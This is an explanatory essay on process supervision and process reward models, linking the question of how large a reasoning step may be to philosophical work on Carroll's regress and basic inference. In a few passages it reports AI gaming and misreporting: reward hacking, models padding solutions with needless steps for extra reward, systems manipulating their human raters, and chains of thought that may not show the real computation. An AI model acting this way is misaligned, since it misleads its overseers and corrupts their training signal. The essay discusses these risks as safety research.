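# How large a reasoning step may be: basic inferences and step size in process supervision

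## Process supervision and the size of a reasoning step

Process supervision trains AI systems by judging every step of a written solution, not just the final answer. Researchers developed it using language models, mainly on mathematics problems. Anyone who uses the method has to decide how much reasoning a single step may contain before it counts as an unjustified leap.

Philosophers were asking a similar question long before language models existed. People make some inferences without any further argument. This seems fine when someone infers "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", but absurd when someone jumps from the axioms of arithmetic straight to a hard theorem, even if the theorem does follow. Logicians and mathematicians face a version of the same problem, because they need to know what a proof may leave out.

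### Judging answers and judging steps

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. If asked how many apples are left after someone eats two from three bags of four, a model might write "3 × 4 = 12", then "12 − 2 = 10", then "The answer is 10".

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer of such a text, while process supervision labels each step. Outcome supervision is easy in mathematics, because a program can compare the answer with a known one. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) drew this contrast for grade-school problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, and Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) took it to harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. If a ten-step solution ends in a wrong answer, an outcome label marks the whole text as wrong and doesn't show which step was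 wrong. Process labels can mark the first six steps as sound and the seventh as the mistake.

People label slowly, so the labels usually go into training a second model, a process reward model or PRM, which then scores steps by itself. Its input is the problem together with the solution up to and including some step. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write the score of step *i* as

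$$r_i = R_\theta(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i),$$

where *p* is the problem, τ₁ to τᵢ₋₁ are the earlier steps, τᵢ is the step under judgement and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. In the simplest version the score lies between 0 and 1, and training pushes it towards 1 on steps that the labeller marked correct and towards 0 on the others. An outcome reward model has the simpler form R(p, τ), one score for one complete solution. Because the earlier steps are part of a PRM's input, the line "so x = 5" can deserve a high score in one solution and a low score in another.

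Engineers can use a trained PRM to pick the best-scoring solution from many samples, or to steer a search by dropping weak partial solutions early. They can also use its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that the model writing the solutions is itself trained on the step-by-step feedback. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work by Lightman and colleagues, presents the method as training a model by rewarding each correct step. In the experiments, however, Lightman and colleagues trained only the reward model on step labels and deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions.

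Both research groups thought step-by-step judgement was safer, for overlapping reasons. Uesato and colleagues started with wrong reasoning that leads to a right answer. It is much harder to find than a wrong final answer, which is easy to filter out, and it does damage in a classroom, where pupils are supposed to learn the reasoning. They also pointed out that people have to understand a step before they can approve it. Reasoning that people can follow may make it easier to notice when a system gets attractive results by bad means, for example by manipulating the people whose reactions count towards its score.

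Lightman and colleagues argue that an outcome is a proxy for good behaviour, and that a model rewarded for outcomes may learn to exploit the difference between the two. Step labels directly reward the kind of reasoning that people endorse.

That argument is plausible, but it depends on labellers being able to see what happened inside a step. If one line compresses a page of algebra, the person labelling it can only ask whether the line came out right, which is outcome supervision again on a smaller scale. (There is a separate worry, that a chain of thought may not record the computation that actually produced the answer. Cutting the text into smaller steps does nothing about that.)

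### Some logical vocabulary

In the argument "42 is divisible by 6; if 42 is divisible by 6, then 42 is even; so 42 is even", the two claims before "so" are the premises and the claim after it is the conclusion. An inference is the move from premises to conclusion. A rule of inference is a pattern that allows this move whenever the premises have the right form. This argument uses modus ponens, which lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". A different rule lets us infer "P" from "P and Q", as in the example of cold, wet weather above.

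A premise is a claim that is true or false and that a person can believe, while a rule is something a person follows. The two are easy to confuse. Someone could believe every sentence in a logic textbook and still never draw a conclusion from any of them.

An inference is truth-preserving if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. "This number is 2047, so it is not prime" is truth-preserving, because 2047 is 23 × 89. An inference is justified if it is epistemically responsible to make, which depends on the person making it as well as on the claims. Someone who divides 2047 by 23, gets exactly 89 and concludes that 2047 is not prime is justified. Someone who concludes this because 2047 doesn't look prime is not justified, even though the premise and conclusion are the same. A labeller who checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premise will therefore accept the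 lucky guess as well as the calculation.

### Three things that "step" can mean

In PRM training, a step is a piece of text that ends at a line break. Uesato and colleagues divided solutions into steps this way, and Lightman and colleagues trained their solution-writing model to use the same format.

A labelled step in process supervision does not always correspond to one inference, although that is what "step" ordinarily means in talk about reasoning. One solution that Lightman and colleagues show in their labelling interface deals with a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. It opens by calling the numerator *x*. That line gets a label as a step but contains no inference, since choosing a name for a number concludes nothing. A few lines later, the model clears both denominators in x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and writes "So 5x = 2(3x-7)". That is also one step,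 but it takes at least two inferences if one multiplies by 5 and by 3x − 7 separately.

"Step" can also mean the amount of reasoning between one line and the next, as when a reader complains that a proof takes too big a step. One could measure this amount by counting applications of rules, timing a reader, or estimating the chance of a mistake. These measures can disagree. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes very few kinds of rule but a great deal of care.

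The terms are clearest if "step" means a piece of text, "inference" means a move of thought, and "size" means how large the inference is. Otherwise, a question like "are smaller steps safer?" could be about shorter pieces of text or smaller inferences. Adding line breaks to a solution increases the number of steps without changing the size of any inference.

### One equation, solved three ways

Suppose the task is to solve 3(x + 2) = 21. The shortest solution has a single line:

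- 3(x + 2) = 21, so x = 5.

A solution of the kind most teachers would accept has two:

- x + 2 = 7.
- So x = 5.

A pedantic solution names a rule for everything it does:

1. 3(x + 2) = 21. (Given.)
2. 3(x + 2)/3 = 21/3. (Dividing both sides of an equation by the same nonzero number keeps them equal.)
3. x + 2 = 7. (Cancel the 3s on the left; 21/3 = 7 on the right.)
4. (x + 2) − 2 = 7 − 2. (Subtracting the same number from both sides keeps them equal.)
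5. x + (2 − 2) = 5. (Regroup the sum on the left; 7 − 2 = 5 on the right.)
6. x = 5. (2 − 2 = 0, and adding 0 changes nothing.)

Every step in all three solutions is truth-preserving, but the solutions differ in how much they leave out. A gap is a place in a written argument where intermediate inferences are missing. The one-line solution plainly has one, and even the six-line version has small gaps, because lines 3, 5 and 6 each combine two inferences.

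It is harder to tell whether any of the three contains a leap, which is an inference too large to be justified as a basic inference. A person makes a basic inference without relying on any other rule or on a belief that the rule is sound. A gap is a feature of a text, whereas a leap is something a person does when inferring. A teacher who writes the one-line solution after dividing and subtracting in her head leaves a gap but makes no leap. A pupil makes a leap if he writes the same line because the last three answers on the worksheet were also 5.

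A practised solver may look at the equation and simply see that x is 5. It is unclear whether years of practice have turned the solution into one justified inference, or whether the old intermediate inferences still occur too fast to notice. We can be even less certain about a language model that prints "x = 5" straight after the equation, because we can't rely on its account of what happened in between.

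Even in the longer versions, whether a step is too large depends on the person. For a child who has never learned to do the same thing to both sides of an equation, "x + 2 = 7" is already a leap. Line 2 of the pedantic version is arguably a leap too, even though it quotes the right rule, because someone can quote a rule without understanding why it holds.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, warn that on difficult problems human labellers may mark down a valid step because they can't follow it, and that a reward model trained on their labels would then restrict a system to human limits. So when a labeller marks a step as "too big", the reasoning may be at fault, or the labeller may be unable to follow a valid step.

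### Why neither extreme works

Large steps hide errors. A pupil solving 3(x + 2) = 21 might expand the left side as 3x + 2, forgetting to multiply the 2, then subtract 2 from 21 and get 15, and then correctly divide 15 by 3. The two mistakes cancel, and the answer is 5, which is correct. Any labeller would reject two lines of the full working, but if the pupil writes the solution as a single line, it is identical to a teacher's one-line solution. A reader can substitute 5 back into the equation and confirm that 3 × 7 = 21, but that only tests the answer. When a solution consists of one step, the step label adds almost nothing to the outcome label, and the safety case for process supervision no longer holds.

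The natural remedy is to ask for more lines, but it is hard to know when to stop. Line 2 of the pedantic solution relies on a general rule about dividing both sides. A strict reader could ask for that rule as an explicit premise, and then ask what justifies inferring line 2 from the enlarged set of premises. Any sentence the writer adds in reply is another premise, and someone still has to infer something from it. Lewis Carroll wrote a famous dialogue about this demand in 1895. If every inference needs an argument before it is acceptable, it seems that nobody will ever reach x = 5.

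Splitting a solution into smaller steps makes it more expensive to label, even without an infinite regress, because each step needs its own label. Zheng and colleagues note that solutions in ProcessBench and PRMBench, two benchmarks for PRMs, average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, so labelling every step takes several times the work of labelling the outcome.

A workable standard has to fall between these extremes, but it must be more specific than "choose a moderate size", because a step that is moderate for one reader can be a leap for another, as the equation above shows.

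### Process reward models in 2026

Process supervision has not become the main way of training models to reason. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, credit much of the recent progress in mathematics and code to reinforcement learning on outcomes that a program can check, such as a final number or the results of software tests. They treat PRMs as a supplement, useful when it is hard to tell from the outcome where the reasoning failed. They see the central difficulty as getting reliable step labels without having people annotate everything. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) addresses the same problem by trying to get more information from outcome labels, which are easy to collect.

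According to Liu and colleagues, PRMs are often the better choice for picking among finished solutions or guiding a search, provided that good step labels exist. Whether reinforcement learning needs them "remains under debate", partly because of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. A PRM is itself a trained model, and *VeriGate* (2026) lists bias, poor calibration and vulnerability to reward hacking among its weaknesses. Step size matters directly here, because a model rewarded for each step can get more reward by adding steps. Liu and colleagues describe models that pad their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps.

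Researchers also haven't settled what a step is. Liu and colleagues say a PRM requires a clear definition of a reasoning step, as well as reliable labels. Zheng and colleagues find that most systems still split solutions at line breaks or similar markers, which often fall in the wrong place for the reasoning. This is especially true in code, where one line may mean little without the block around it. They know of no principled method for finding where a logical thought begins and ends.

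## Lewis Carroll's regress and why some inferences must go unargued

Lewis Carroll, the logician who wrote *Alice in Wonderland*, worked out what happens if a writer tries to satisfy a reader who keeps asking why the next line follows. He published the result as *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a three-page dialogue in the philosophy journal *Mind*.

### The dialogue

The Tortoise takes a small argument from Euclid's geometry and has Achilles write it in a notebook. In slightly modernised wording, it goes:

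- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles thinks that anyone who accepts A and B has to accept Z. The Tortoise asks him to imagine a reader who believes A and B but doesn't accept a further claim:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise then asks Achilles to treat it as that reader and to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles can think only of asking it to accept C. The Tortoise agrees, provided that he writes C down. Achilles then says that it must accept Z, and when the Tortoise asks why, he answers that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise points out that this is another "if" statement, which a reader might also fail to see, so Achilles writes it down as D.

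The Tortoise accepts D but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that Logic would now force it to. The Tortoise replies that anything Logic is good enough to tell it is worth writing down, so they add E. Months later the notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

The additions follow a pattern. If we write C₁ for C, C₂ for D and so on, then

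$$C_1 = (A \wedge B) \to Z, \qquad C_{n+1} = (A \wedge B \wedge C_1 \wedge \dots \wedge C_n) \to Z,$$

where ∧ means "and" and → means "if … then". Before Achilles adds anything, the reader has to apply a general claim about equal things to this triangle. Once C is in the notebook, the reader can get to Z by modus ponens instead, from "A and B" and "if A and B, then Z". D records that this use of modus ponens is truth-preserving. But a reader who wants to use D has to apply modus ponens again, to a longer sentence, and the same goes for E and everything after it. These later premises don't even contain information about triangles, because from D onwards each of them is true whatever A, B and Z happen to mean.

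Achilles goes wrong as soon as he asks the Tortoise to accept C. If A and B are enough for Z, he has no reason to ask for C. Once he agrees that he can't expect the Tortoise to infer Z before accepting C, he has no good reason to refuse D.

The Tortoise accepts all the sentences that Achilles writes down but never infers anything from them. Modus ponens is a rule, but whenever Achilles appeals to it, the Tortoise gets him to write down a premise instead.

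### The argument behind the dialogue

Carroll drew no explicit moral, so philosophers have had to reconstruct the argument. Call the claim that an inference's premises support its conclusion the principle of that inference. C, for example, is the principle of the inference from A and B to Z. The simplest reconstruction is then:

1. An inference is justified only if its principle is among its premises.
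2. Adding the principle to the premises creates a new inference, from more premises, and the new inference has a principle of its own.
3. So however many principles a person adds, the inference they end up with still lacks its own principle.
4. So no inference is justified.

Some inferences clearly are justified, and line 2 is hard to dispute, so we must reject line 1. Few people would mind rejecting it as worded, but the idea behind it is harder to give up. Pavese (2021), in *Reasoning and Presuppositions*, borrows an example from Paul Boghossian. Suppose someone who has never heard of Fermat's Last Theorem notes that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and that n is greater than 2, and concludes that xⁿ + yⁿ doesn't equal zⁿ. The theorem guarantees that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are, but the person isn't justified in drawing it. They seem to need some appreciation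 that the premises support the conclusion. Philosophers call this requirement the Taking Condition.

Pavese shows that the regress returns if one accepts this requirement together with three other natural assumptions:

- Reasoning requires taking the premises to support the conclusion.
- Reasoning is a process that starts from beliefs in the premises, passes through the taking, and ends in a belief in the conclusion.
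- The taking is itself a belief, or something close to one.
- That belief works as one more premise.

Each of the main responses gives up one of these. Sinan Dogramaci and Crispin Wright, among others, drop the taking requirement. On their view reasoning can be blind, meaning that a person may infer Z from A and B without any view on whether A and B support Z. Pavese objects that this makes it hard to explain why we can criticise reasoning at all. If a depressed person's happy thoughts always set off unhappy ones, that is unfortunate, but it is not an unjustified inference, and a defender of blind reasoning needs to explain the difference.

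Matthew Boyle and Markos Valaris deny that reasoning is a process. On their view, to infer Z is just to believe it in virtue of believing that A and B support it. This may fit some inferences, but Pavese replies that people also trace out the consequences of premises one by one, which takes time, and the regress arises again there. (Solving an equation on paper is surely a case of this.)

John Broome and Boghossian agree that inferring requires taking the premises to support the conclusion, but they treat this taking as a disposition, such as the disposition to follow a rule, rather than a belief. Pavese objects that the depressed person from the earlier example could also count as following a rule, namely "happy thought, therefore unhappy thought".

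Pavese herself proposes that the taking is a belief but not a premise. She compares reasoning to a ball dispenser. How fast a ball comes out depends on the ball and on the slope of the chute, but the slope is not another ball. Similarly, someone who says "A and B, therefore Z" presupposes that Z follows, and this presupposition belongs to the structure of the argument. By challenging the presupposition, the Tortoise turns it into a premise, and the longer argument then has a new presupposition to challenge. Pavese considers this uncooperative because competent speakers already know that an instance of modus ponens holds.

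Her diagnosis explains well how the Tortoise keeps the regress going. It also means that nobody can write down everything their reasoning relies on. But which of the four assumptions is false matters little for step size, because in every case a person who reaches a conclusion relies on something besides premises.

### An internalist reply

Internalists about justification hold, roughly, that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the person who has it. The Tortoise's regress threatens their view most. In *What the Internalist Should Say to the Tortoise*, Fumerton (2015) defends a requirement similar to line 1. To be ideally justified in believing P on the basis of E, a person must be justified in believing both E and that E makes P probable, with entailment as the strongest form of making probable. Critics think he repeats Achilles's mistake.

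An internalist can keep the requirement by holding that a person doesn't have to infer the belief about support from anything, because someone who thinks about A and B can simply see that they entail Z. This stops the demand for further justification, but as Pavese points out, it doesn't by itself stop the regress of premises. If the belief about support is one more premise, the person still has to infer Z from the larger set, however well justified that belief is. So the internalist also has to deny that the belief works as a premise.

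Fumerton's view depends on a strong claim about what people can see directly. The claim is plausible for A, B and Z, but much less plausible for a chemist who infers that a liquid is acidic because litmus paper turned red, since nobody can tell that red litmus indicates acid just by thinking about it. The chemist would need an argument that relies on support relations the chemist can see. Children who infer sensibly but have no views about support would also fail his requirement, although Fumerton can answer that it describes an ideal. He also recognises that a version of Carroll's puzzle may threaten strong internalist accounts of justification without inference.

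If the reply works, it suggests a limit on how large an unargued inference may be. The inference would be small enough when the person can directly see that the premises support the conclusion. But this limit would differ from person to person, and it comes from a theory of what people can see, which has to be defended separately.

### Acquiring a rule by accepting a statement

In lectures in 1974, Saul Kripke used Carroll's dialogue to attack the idea that people can choose their logic as they choose a scientific theory. Romina Birman, then publishing as Padró, later named the difficulty the adoption problem. For certain basic rules, someone who already infers by the rule doesn't need to adopt it, and someone who lacks the rule can't acquire it by accepting a statement of it.

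Fairbank and Hlobil (2025) retell Kripke's example in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*. A cooperative person believes that all ravens are black and knows that there is a raven in a closed box. Asked whether it is black, they don't know, because they have never used universal instantiation, the rule for inferring a claim about one thing of a kind from a claim about all of them. Someone tells them that all universal statements imply each of their instances, and they believe it. But to use this new belief, they would have to infer that the statement about ravens implies each of its instances, and that inference also requires universal instantiation, which they can't do.

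An obvious objection is that people learn to reason better, often after someone has explained a rule to them. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, treat inference as a skill. They think a person could train to follow a rule of inference the way an athlete can learn the Fosbury Flop, a high-jump technique, by reading instructions and practising until the movements become automatic. Padró rules out training by definition, because she requires that the person infer by the principle solely because they accept it. Devitt and Roberts reply that by that standard nobody could learn any skill from instructions, since learning a skill always takes practice too.

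That seems right about learning, but according to Fairbank and Hlobil, defenders of the adoption problem need not deny that people can learn to reason logically. They deny that merely accepting a principle is enough. Devitt and Roberts agree with them on this point, which is the one that matters here. Devitt and Roberts also describe how a rule can operate without being stated. A mechanical calculator adds according to rules that exist only in the way its parts move. A computer does follow rules stored in its memory, but only because its hardware embodies other rules that make the stored ones take effect.

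Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the “Adoption Problem” and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, find a more serious weakness. The raven argument works only if following a general rule means inferring what to do from a statement of the rule. But a tennis player who has decided to come to the net after first serves and stay back after second serves can act on that policy without deducing anything during a point. If a logical rule can guide someone directly in this way, the argument fails.

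Boghossian and Wright offer a different argument for a similar conclusion. Any statement of universal instantiation contains the word "all" or an equivalent. A learner whose understanding of "all" doesn't yet let them infer particular cases will read the statement with that same limited understanding, so it can't teach them to make those inferences. The statement might still happen to trigger the right habit, but its content wouldn't have guided them.

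Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, applies Carroll's dialogue to minds in general in *Created Already In Motion* (2008). He argues that a mind needs what he calls dynamics as well as beliefs. A dynamic is a process in a physical system, such as adding Y to its beliefs whenever it holds X and "if X then Y". A rock has no such dynamic, so no number of premises will persuade it. Yudkowsky makes the same point about action. A mind could believe that it should pull a toddler off the train tracks and still not move, if nothing in it turned such beliefs into movement.

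In the comments, one reader objected that the Tortoise would demand a second dynamic for running the first. The reply, that a dynamic is a process rather than a claim, seems correct, because a process that is already running doesn't depend on anyone accepting a claim about it. Another reader observed that having to start somewhere doesn't mean starting in the right place, which is a real limitation. A mind that added X whenever it held Y and "if X then Y" would also have a running dynamic, but it would often go from true beliefs to false ones.

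### Which rules, and how large

The regress establishes that not every rule can be turned into a premise. Wherever Achilles stops writing, drawing a conclusion from the premises in the notebook still takes a rule that isn't one of them. *Norms, reasons and reasoning*, a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Reasons and Normativity*, defends the even more modest view that the regress shows nothing substantive about how knowing a principle connects to reasoning with it, unless one adds contentious assumptions that people usually leave undefended.

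The regress also leaves open which rules people must use without argument, because premises can replace most rules. Someone who infers "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet" could add the premise "if it is cold and wet, then it is cold" and use modus ponens instead. Logicians have built systems this way, with several axioms and modus ponens as the only rule. In one standard system, a proof of "if P then P" takes five lines. Other systems have many rules and no axioms, and prove the same thing almost immediately. Both kinds avoid the regress because each has at least one rule that isn't a premise.

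Philosophers also disagree about which rules, if any, a reasoner must have before adopting others. Fairbank and Hlobil report that Suki Finn counts universal instantiation and modus ponens among them, that Péter Susanszky argues for adjunction (inferring "P and Q" from "P" and "Q"), and that Corine Besson thinks no logical rule is required because recognising patterns and substituting into them is enough.

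The regress doesn't determine which rules a reasoner may use without argument, so it doesn't limit their size. A reasoner could have a built-in rule that takes it directly from "n is greater than 2" to the conclusion that xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ for positive whole numbers. This rule would stop the regress as well as modus ponens does, because the reasoner uses it without adding it as a premise. Most people would still call the inference a leap. Carroll's argument shows that some inferences must go unargued, but it doesn't show which ones may. The philosopher Joshua Schechter has asked what could make small unargued inferences acceptable and large ones unacceptable.

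The adoption problem doesn't limit how large a basic inference can be, since it concerns only the few rules that people need in order to apply any stated rule. Someone who has those can pick up much larger ones by reading. Suppose a pupil learns that any equation a(x + b) = c, with a not equal to 0, has the solution x = c/a − b. The pupil can then get from 3(x + 2) = 21 to x = 5 by substitution. At first the formula is a premise, but after enough practice the pupil may stop consulting it. Devitt and Roberts cite research by Caitlin Tenison and John Anderson on how people learn to multiply 3 by 5. In that research, the answer eventually comes almost as a reflex, without the learner retrieving a stored fact. So training can enlarge the inferences a person makes without argument, but the regress doesn't help determine whether those larger inferences are justified.

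### Adding reasons to the equation

Suppose a writer tries to leave nothing unargued and adds a reason to each line of the two-line solution:

- x + 2 = 7, and this follows because dividing both sides of an equation by 3 keeps them equal.
- So x = 5, and this follows because subtracting 2 from both sides keeps them equal.

If the reasons are comments on the inferences, they leave the inferences unchanged. If they are premises, the reader has to apply a general claim about equations to this equation by universal instantiation, use modus ponens to get the result, and still work out that 21/3 is 7. This replaces one unargued inference about an equation with several smaller ones, and adding "and this follows because…" to each of those would have the same effect.

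Stated reasons can still be useful because they show which rule the writer claims to have used, and a labeller can check whether that rule applies. For example, a pupil who goes from x² = 5x to x = 5 has lost the solution x = 0. If the pupil writes "because I divided both sides by x", the labeller can see that the division fails when x is 0.

But the labeller has to make inferences too. However many reasons a solution gives, the labeller must at some point judge, without further argument, that a line follows from what is on the page. A guideline to reject every step that relies on an unstated rule would require labellers to reject all three solutions to 3(x + 2) = 21, including the pedantic one.

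## Basic inferences and justification without a supporting argument

Like labellers, anyone who reasons will eventually make a basic inference, with no further rule to back it up. If basic inferences were never justified, no conclusion reached through them would be justified either. So philosophers have tried to explain how someone can be justified in making an inference that they can't defend.

Suppose a pupil believes that 738 is divisible by 9, and that if 738 is divisible by 9, then it is divisible by 3. She concludes that 738 is divisible by 3. She has never heard of modus ponens, and when her teacher asks why her conclusion follows, she has no answer. Most people would still call her inference justified. They would not say this of the Fermat inference, in which someone who has never heard of the theorem goes straight from "n is greater than 2" to the theorem's conclusion. A good account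 of basic inference should explain both judgments, or give a strong reason for rejecting one of them.

Logicians also call principles "basic", but in a different sense. Carlson (2022), in *Anti-Exceptionalism and the Justification of Basic Logical Principles*, calls a principle systematically basic if proofs in a logical system rely on it but the system has no non-trivial proof of it. Whether a principle is basic in this sense depends on the system. Modus ponens is systematically basic in many systems, but it can be derived in a system with three other rules. The first goes from "if P then Q" to "not-P or Q", the second goes from P to "not-not-P", and the third, disjunctive syllogism, goes from those two results to Q. The pupil's inference is basic regardless of the system, because she goes straight from her premises to her conclusion.

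### Using modus ponens to prove modus ponens

Proving that modus ponens is truth-preserving may not help the pupil, because a proof needs rules of its own. The derivation above relies on three other rules, and the pupil could be just as speechless about those. If the teacher instead explains what makes an "if" sentence true, the last step of the explanation is modus ponens again: "If P then Q" is true only when, if P is true, Q is true; P is true; so Q is true. Carlson points out that the more technical proofs in logic textbooks have the same feature.

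An argument is rule-circular if it uses a rule to show that the same rule is good. It differs from a premise-circular argument, which has its conclusion among its premises. Wright (2018), in *Logical Non-Cognitivism*, gives a short example. Besides modus ponens it uses conditional proof, the rule that lets someone who has derived a result from an assumption conclude "if the assumption, then the result":

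1. P. (Assumption.)
2. If P, then Q. (Assumption.)
3. Q. (From 1 and 2, by modus ponens.)
4. If (if P then Q), then Q. (Conditional proof, giving up assumption 2.)
5. If P, then if (if P then Q), then Q. (Conditional proof, giving up assumption 1.)

Line 5 rests on no assumptions, and it puts into one sentence what modus ponens allows.

This wouldn't persuade anyone who refuses to use modus ponens, and its defenders don't intend it to. They think people who already reason well by a rule can use it to learn that the rule is valid. Wright imagines a slow student in an introductory logic class who can't see the point of modus ponens until the teacher talks through the meaning of "if". The student uses the rule without noticing while following the explanation, and then recognises the rule.

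Someone may object that the pupil needs to know that modus ponens is valid before learning anything by using it. Wright calls this principle "Tortoise" and rejects it as far too demanding. Children learn by reasoning before they have any concept of validity, just as they learn by looking before they know anything about eyes. If that is right, the pupil can know that 738 is divisible by 3 without the proof.

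Another worry is that bad rules can pass the same test. The logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules: from P, infer "P tonk Q", and from "P tonk Q", infer Q. Together they let someone infer any claim from any other. Yet someone who uses the tonk rules can "prove" them in the same way one proves modus ponens. Wright replies that modus ponens, unlike tonk, really is valid, and that a sound method can produce knowledge even if an unsound one looks similar. That seems fair, although it won't help anyone still trying to find out which rules are sound.

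Dogramaci (2010), in *Knowledge of Validity*, raises a more serious objection. He imagines Sasha, who reasons well by modus ponens and wonders whether the rule is valid. She considers an arbitrary case in which P and "if P then Q" are both true, uses modus ponens to conclude that Q is true in that case, and generalises to all cases.

Sasha also uses statistical inference, which is sensible. If she believes that m is an F and that 99.999% of Fs are Gs, and has no reason to think otherwise, she infers that m is a G. She considers an arbitrary case in which the two premises are true, infers that m is a G in that case, and generalises as before. She concludes that statistical inference never leads from truth to falsehood. This is wrong, because it can lead from the true premises that Ringo Starr is a person and that 99.999% of people are not Ringo Starr to the false conclusion that Ringo Starr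 is not Ringo Starr.

Dogramaci finds Sasha's second argument reasonable until she generalises. He concludes that, contrary to what students learn in logic classes, reasoning about an arbitrary case is not enough to justify a claim about every case. Sasha's argument for modus ponens works only if she already has some justification for believing the rule is valid, in which case she doesn't need the argument. She can't rely on the rule's good track record either, because that would not support the near-certainty people have about it. Mathematicians had plenty of evidence of that kind for Fermat's Last Theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it.

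Wright reaches a similar conclusion about his five-line proof. Line 5 is supposed to hold for any P and Q. To see that it does, a person has to ask whether each line would still follow if P and Q were different, which amounts to asking whether the rules are valid.

These objections seem to defeat the idea that people learn from rule-circular proofs that modus ponens is valid. But they don't apply to the pupil, because her conclusion was about 738, not about every inference of a certain form. Dogramaci also grants that people can reason well by a rule before they have any belief about its validity.

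### Reliability and insight

Boghossian's part of *Blind Reasoning* (2003), a two-part exchange with Williamson, considers two simple accounts of what justifies the pupil's inference if she doesn't need a proof. Both require that she is justified in believing her premises and that this justification doesn't depend on her already believing the conclusion, but they differ on what else she needs.

Externalists say that an inference only has to follow a valid pattern to be justified. On this view the pupil's inference is justified, but so is the Fermat inference, because its pattern is valid too. Boghossian adds Laurence BonJour's case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. One day Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. Boghossian thinks that Norman is not justified, because it is irresponsible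 of him to hold the belief.

An externalist could restrict the account to simple inferences, so that it counts the pupil's inference as justified but not the Fermat one. Boghossian asks what "simple" could mean here. If a simple inference is one whose validity is easy to see, then seeing its validity is what justifies it, and reliability no longer explains the justification. If "simple" means something else, the externalist has to explain why simplicity should affect justification at all. Anyone who wants to allow small steps and forbid large ones has to answer this challenge.

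Internalists require instead that the pupil be able to know, just by reflecting, that her premises give her a good reason for her conclusion. Her silence doesn't show that she can't know this, since she might see it if she thought for longer. But Boghossian argues that she couldn't get this knowledge by argument, because the argument would use modus ponens, the rule whose use she is trying to justify.

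BonJour holds that people can directly see that such a conclusion must be true if the premises are. Boghossian complains that nobody has explained what this seeing consists in. Eyesight depends on a causal link between the eye and what it sees, and there can't be a causal link to something as abstract as the meaning of "if".

Boghossian also thinks the insight would not help, because the pupil would need modus ponens to use it. If she sees that all inferences by modus ponens are valid, she still has to reason that hers is one of them and is therefore valid. If she sees only that this particular inference is valid, she still has to infer from this that she is justified in believing that 738 is divisible by 3.

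Wright suggests, on the internalist's behalf and without endorsing the idea, that the insight could justify the conclusion directly, as seeing a blue sky justifies believing that it is blue. Boghossian answers that the gap between the insight and the conclusion is too large. Someone who sees dark clouds and believes that it will rain has made an inference, even if it doesn't feel like one, and he thinks the same is true of someone who moves from the insight to the conclusion. He admits that his criterion for when a gap is too large is rough, so this part of his case is weaker than the rest.

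### Blind but blameless

Boghossian concludes that some inferences must be blind and still justify their conclusions. An inference is blind if the person making it cannot know anything about whether it is a good one. He takes the word from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that he obeys a rule blindly. Boghossian keeps the idea from Norman's case that a justified belief must be blameless, but he denies that being blameless requires having a reason available on reflection. He then has to explain why the pupil is blameless and Norman isn't.

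Gilbert Harman's simple explanation is that people have to start from the beliefs and methods they already have, and are justified in keeping them until a conflict arises. By this standard the pupil is justified, but so is someone who has always made the Fermat inference and never met a conflict. Boghossian objects instead that people can't tell what conflicts with what unless they already have some logic, so Harman's view assumes the rules it should explain.

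Another option is to list the permitted rules, such as modus ponens and a few others, and deny that they have anything deeper in common. A list would settle how large a basic inference may be. But Boghossian finds it hard to believe that nothing explains why a rule belongs on the list, and without a reason for including rules, a teacher could add Fermat's Last Theorem.

His own explanation is that nobody could have the concept "if" without inferring by modus ponens, so the pupil can't be at fault for doing so. Williamson challenges this account of what it takes to have a concept in his half of *Blind Reasoning*. In *Meaning and Justification*, Schechter and Enoch argue that facts about meaning can't fundamentally explain why people are justified in using modus ponens.

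### What makes it an inference

Boghossian later came to doubt his own explanation, after asking what an inference is. In *What is inference?* (2012), he defends the Taking Condition and adds that a person must draw the conclusion because they take the premises to support it. Without this, he thinks, we couldn't tell inferences from associations like the depressed person's.

Boghossian gives two further reasons to think that inferring involves taking the premises to support the conclusion. The first is that a mathematician should be troubled to hear that her inference isn't deductively valid, while a scientist who meant only to draw a probable conclusion need not be. The difference seems to lie in how each takes the premises to be related to the conclusion. The second is that inferring Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic seems impossible, not just unjustified. He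 thinks this is because ordinary people can't take the axioms to support the theorem without going through a proof, although someone like the mathematician Ramanujan might be able to do so for theorems the rest of us find far from obvious.

This condition limits the size of inferences only weakly. An overconfident student could be convinced, for no good reason, that the axioms support the theorem. He would then satisfy the condition and still be making a leap.

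Boghossian knows that the condition threatens to restart Carroll's regress and tries several ways of avoiding it. If the taking is a belief about premises and conclusions, it seems too sophisticated for young children. He describes a boy playing hide-and-seek who sees his friend's bicycle against a tree, decides that his friend wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that his friend must be behind the hedge. If the taking is a simpler belief, or an intuition that the conclusion follows, the child still seems to need an inference to get from that belief or intuition to the conclusion.

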